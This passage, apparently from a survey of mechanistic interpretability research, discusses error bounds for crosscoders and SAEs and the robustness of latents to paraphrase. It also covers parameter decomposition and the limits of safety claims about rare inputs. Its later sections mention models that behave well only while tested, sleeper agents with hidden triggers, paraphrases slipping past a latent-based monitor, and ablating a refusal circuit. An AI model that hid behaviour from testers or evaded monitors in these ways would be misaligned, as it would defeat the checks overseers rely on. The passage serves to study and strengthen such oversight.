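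*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. It starts from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE except that a single set of latents reconstructs the activations of many layers. If ε_l is the largest possible error after layer l, then

ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_{l−1} + e_l,

where K_l is the most by which layer l can magnify a difference and e_l is the new error that arises there. With K_l = 2 and e_l = 0.1 in every layer, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and 102 after ten.

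The paper reports informative bounds for individual MLP layers but none for a complete model. Part of e_l comes from several latents acting on the same neuron, so the researchers added a training penalty that favours one dominant latent per neuron. In a small model that writes children's stories, keeping only the dominant latents then preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. This should make proofs easier, but the aim is still to prove a low loss on the training dataset, and such a proof would not cover other inputs.

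### Guarantees in the neighbourhood of one sentence

A more modest guarantee covers only small changes to a given input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replace words in a sentence with synonyms, enclose the resulting activations in a continuous region, and calculate an upper bound on an SAE's reconstruction error within it. Current software can't carry such a region through a whole language model, so they construct a new one at each layer from the activations of altered sentences, and the guarantee applies to only one layer at a time.

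For the SAE at layer 1 of GPT-2, the guarantee was typically that no entry of the reconstruction was off by more than 1. That is not very reassuring, because changing the words can shift the model's activations by a similar amount. The guarantees were weaker in later layers. The reconstructions themselves were also worse there, as a direct search found larger errors. Fine-tuning an SAE at layer 6 with the guaranteed error limit as part of the objective lowered that limit by about 90%.

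The strongest latents, which a reader would see, are also sensitive to rewording. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the average overlap between the 20 strongest latents before and after a change was equivalent to about 11 shared latents when one word was replaced with a synonym, and fewer than 5 after a full paraphrase. Other models and methods were more stable, with up to about 18 of the 20 unchanged after a single synonym. Some of this change correctly reflects the model, whose predicted next word also changed in 21% of the single-synonym tests. Even so, a safety monitor that looks for a latent about pathogens could miss a reworded request with the same meaning.

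### Splitting up the weights

SAEs and crosscoders describe activations, which exist only when the model runs on an input. The weights are the same for every input, so splitting them into understandable parts might give an account that applies everywhere. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. For a weight matrix W, the decomposition is

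W = U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + ... + Δ,

where each product is one of the simple matrices, called subcomponents, and Δ is whatever they leave out.

This equation holds exactly, so running all the subcomponents together reproduces the original model on any input. But thousands of subcomponents are no easier to understand than the original matrix, so the decomposition is useful only if each input needs only a few of them. Establishing that requires data. The training procedure finds the subcomponents by running the model on text and favouring solutions in which few matter at a time. A second network, trained on the same text, then estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). These estimates are extrapolations when the input is unlike the training text.

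Related methods also need data. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that selects the components with the highest attributions for a batch of examples, and another that reconstructs gradients computed from individual samples.

The method has one advantage over an ordinary circuit search. If two parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel on familiar text, removing both changes nothing, so a circuit search may drop them even though they might not cancel on new text. Bushnaq and colleagues require that the model still work after removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, wholly or partly. Removing just one of the two parts changes the output, so the method has to keep both. This is a good reason to expect its accounts to transfer better to new inputs. It doesn't solve the problem of the veto in the alarm, because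 the veto's input x1 − x2 is zero on all the familiar data, so removing any fraction of the veto leaves the familiar outputs unchanged.

The decomposition of the language model has 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of them ever matter noticeably, and an average of 205 matter at a given position. The table shows the model's loss on held-out text.

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
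| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only the important subcomponents | 2.94 to 3.02, depending on the cutoff |

The differences are larger than they look, because the original model had already reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training. The requirement about combinations also holds only approximately. When an algorithm searched for the most damaging way to weaken the unimportant subcomponents, the divergence from the original model's output probabilities (0 means identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable. Still, the result shows that many subcomponents with low importance scores can together have a large effect, even on ordinary text.

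One motive for parameter decomposition was that descriptions of activations make it hard to predict how a model's algorithm will perform on another distribution. The bracket experiments suggest a direct test of whether parameter decomposition does better. Researchers could keep only the subcomponents rated important, run the reduced model on several unfamiliar kinds of text, and check whether its outputs still match the original's.

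### Safety claims about rare inputs

Developers most need to predict behaviour on rare inputs when a failure there would be dangerous. Suppose a model produces harmful output on one input in a million. A test on 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Studying the internals might reveal the responsible mechanism without first finding an input that triggers it. But if the mechanism is active only on those rare inputs, a study that looks for circuits or latents using the same 100,000 inputs also has about a 90% chance of missing it. In that case, the study would describe only the model's ordinary behaviour.

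In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. They add that behavioural tests can miss a model that behaves well only while developers are testing it, and they discuss how to combine behavioural evidence with evidence from a model's internals.

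Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that a claim about a mechanism should predict what happens under a controlled change in the inputs that preserves the supposed mechanism but breaks the shortcuts that could have produced the same results. Switching to badly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets is such a change, because counting no longer gives the right answer. The test is needed because an explanation checked only on the distribution that produced it can give an illusion of understanding, as with the BERT neuron that seemed to have three meanings.

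They also argue that researchers should study how mechanisms develop during training, not just the finished model. The first-bracket shortcut shows how this could help with rare inputs. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have classified the test strings by their first bracket earlier in training. Saved versions of a model from that period could help researchers find old mechanisms that ordinary inputs no longer reveal. Researchers would still need to test the model on unusual strings, which were necessary to recognise the shortcut here.

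Finding a mechanism is more informative than failing to find one. Once researchers know how part of a network works, they can design an input that should make it fail. Li and colleagues mention a study by Gurnee and colleagues that did this successfully, using a model's attention patterns to construct a visual illusion for it. In early work on detecting hidden mechanisms, *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that interactions between latents may help to identify sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. If a search finds nothing suspicious, however, the mechanism may be absent or just inactive on the inputs tested.

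Suppose a developer identifies a circuit that makes a chat model refuse harmful requests in English, and ablating it stops the refusals. This is evidence that the circuit causes refusals for requests like the ones tested. Before claiming that the model also refuses requests in a rare language or hidden in computer code, the developer should predict what it will do with such requests and then run them. If the model refuses, the developer should check that the same circuit is responsible. If it complies, the developer should find out whether the circuit stayed inactive or another part of the network overrode it.
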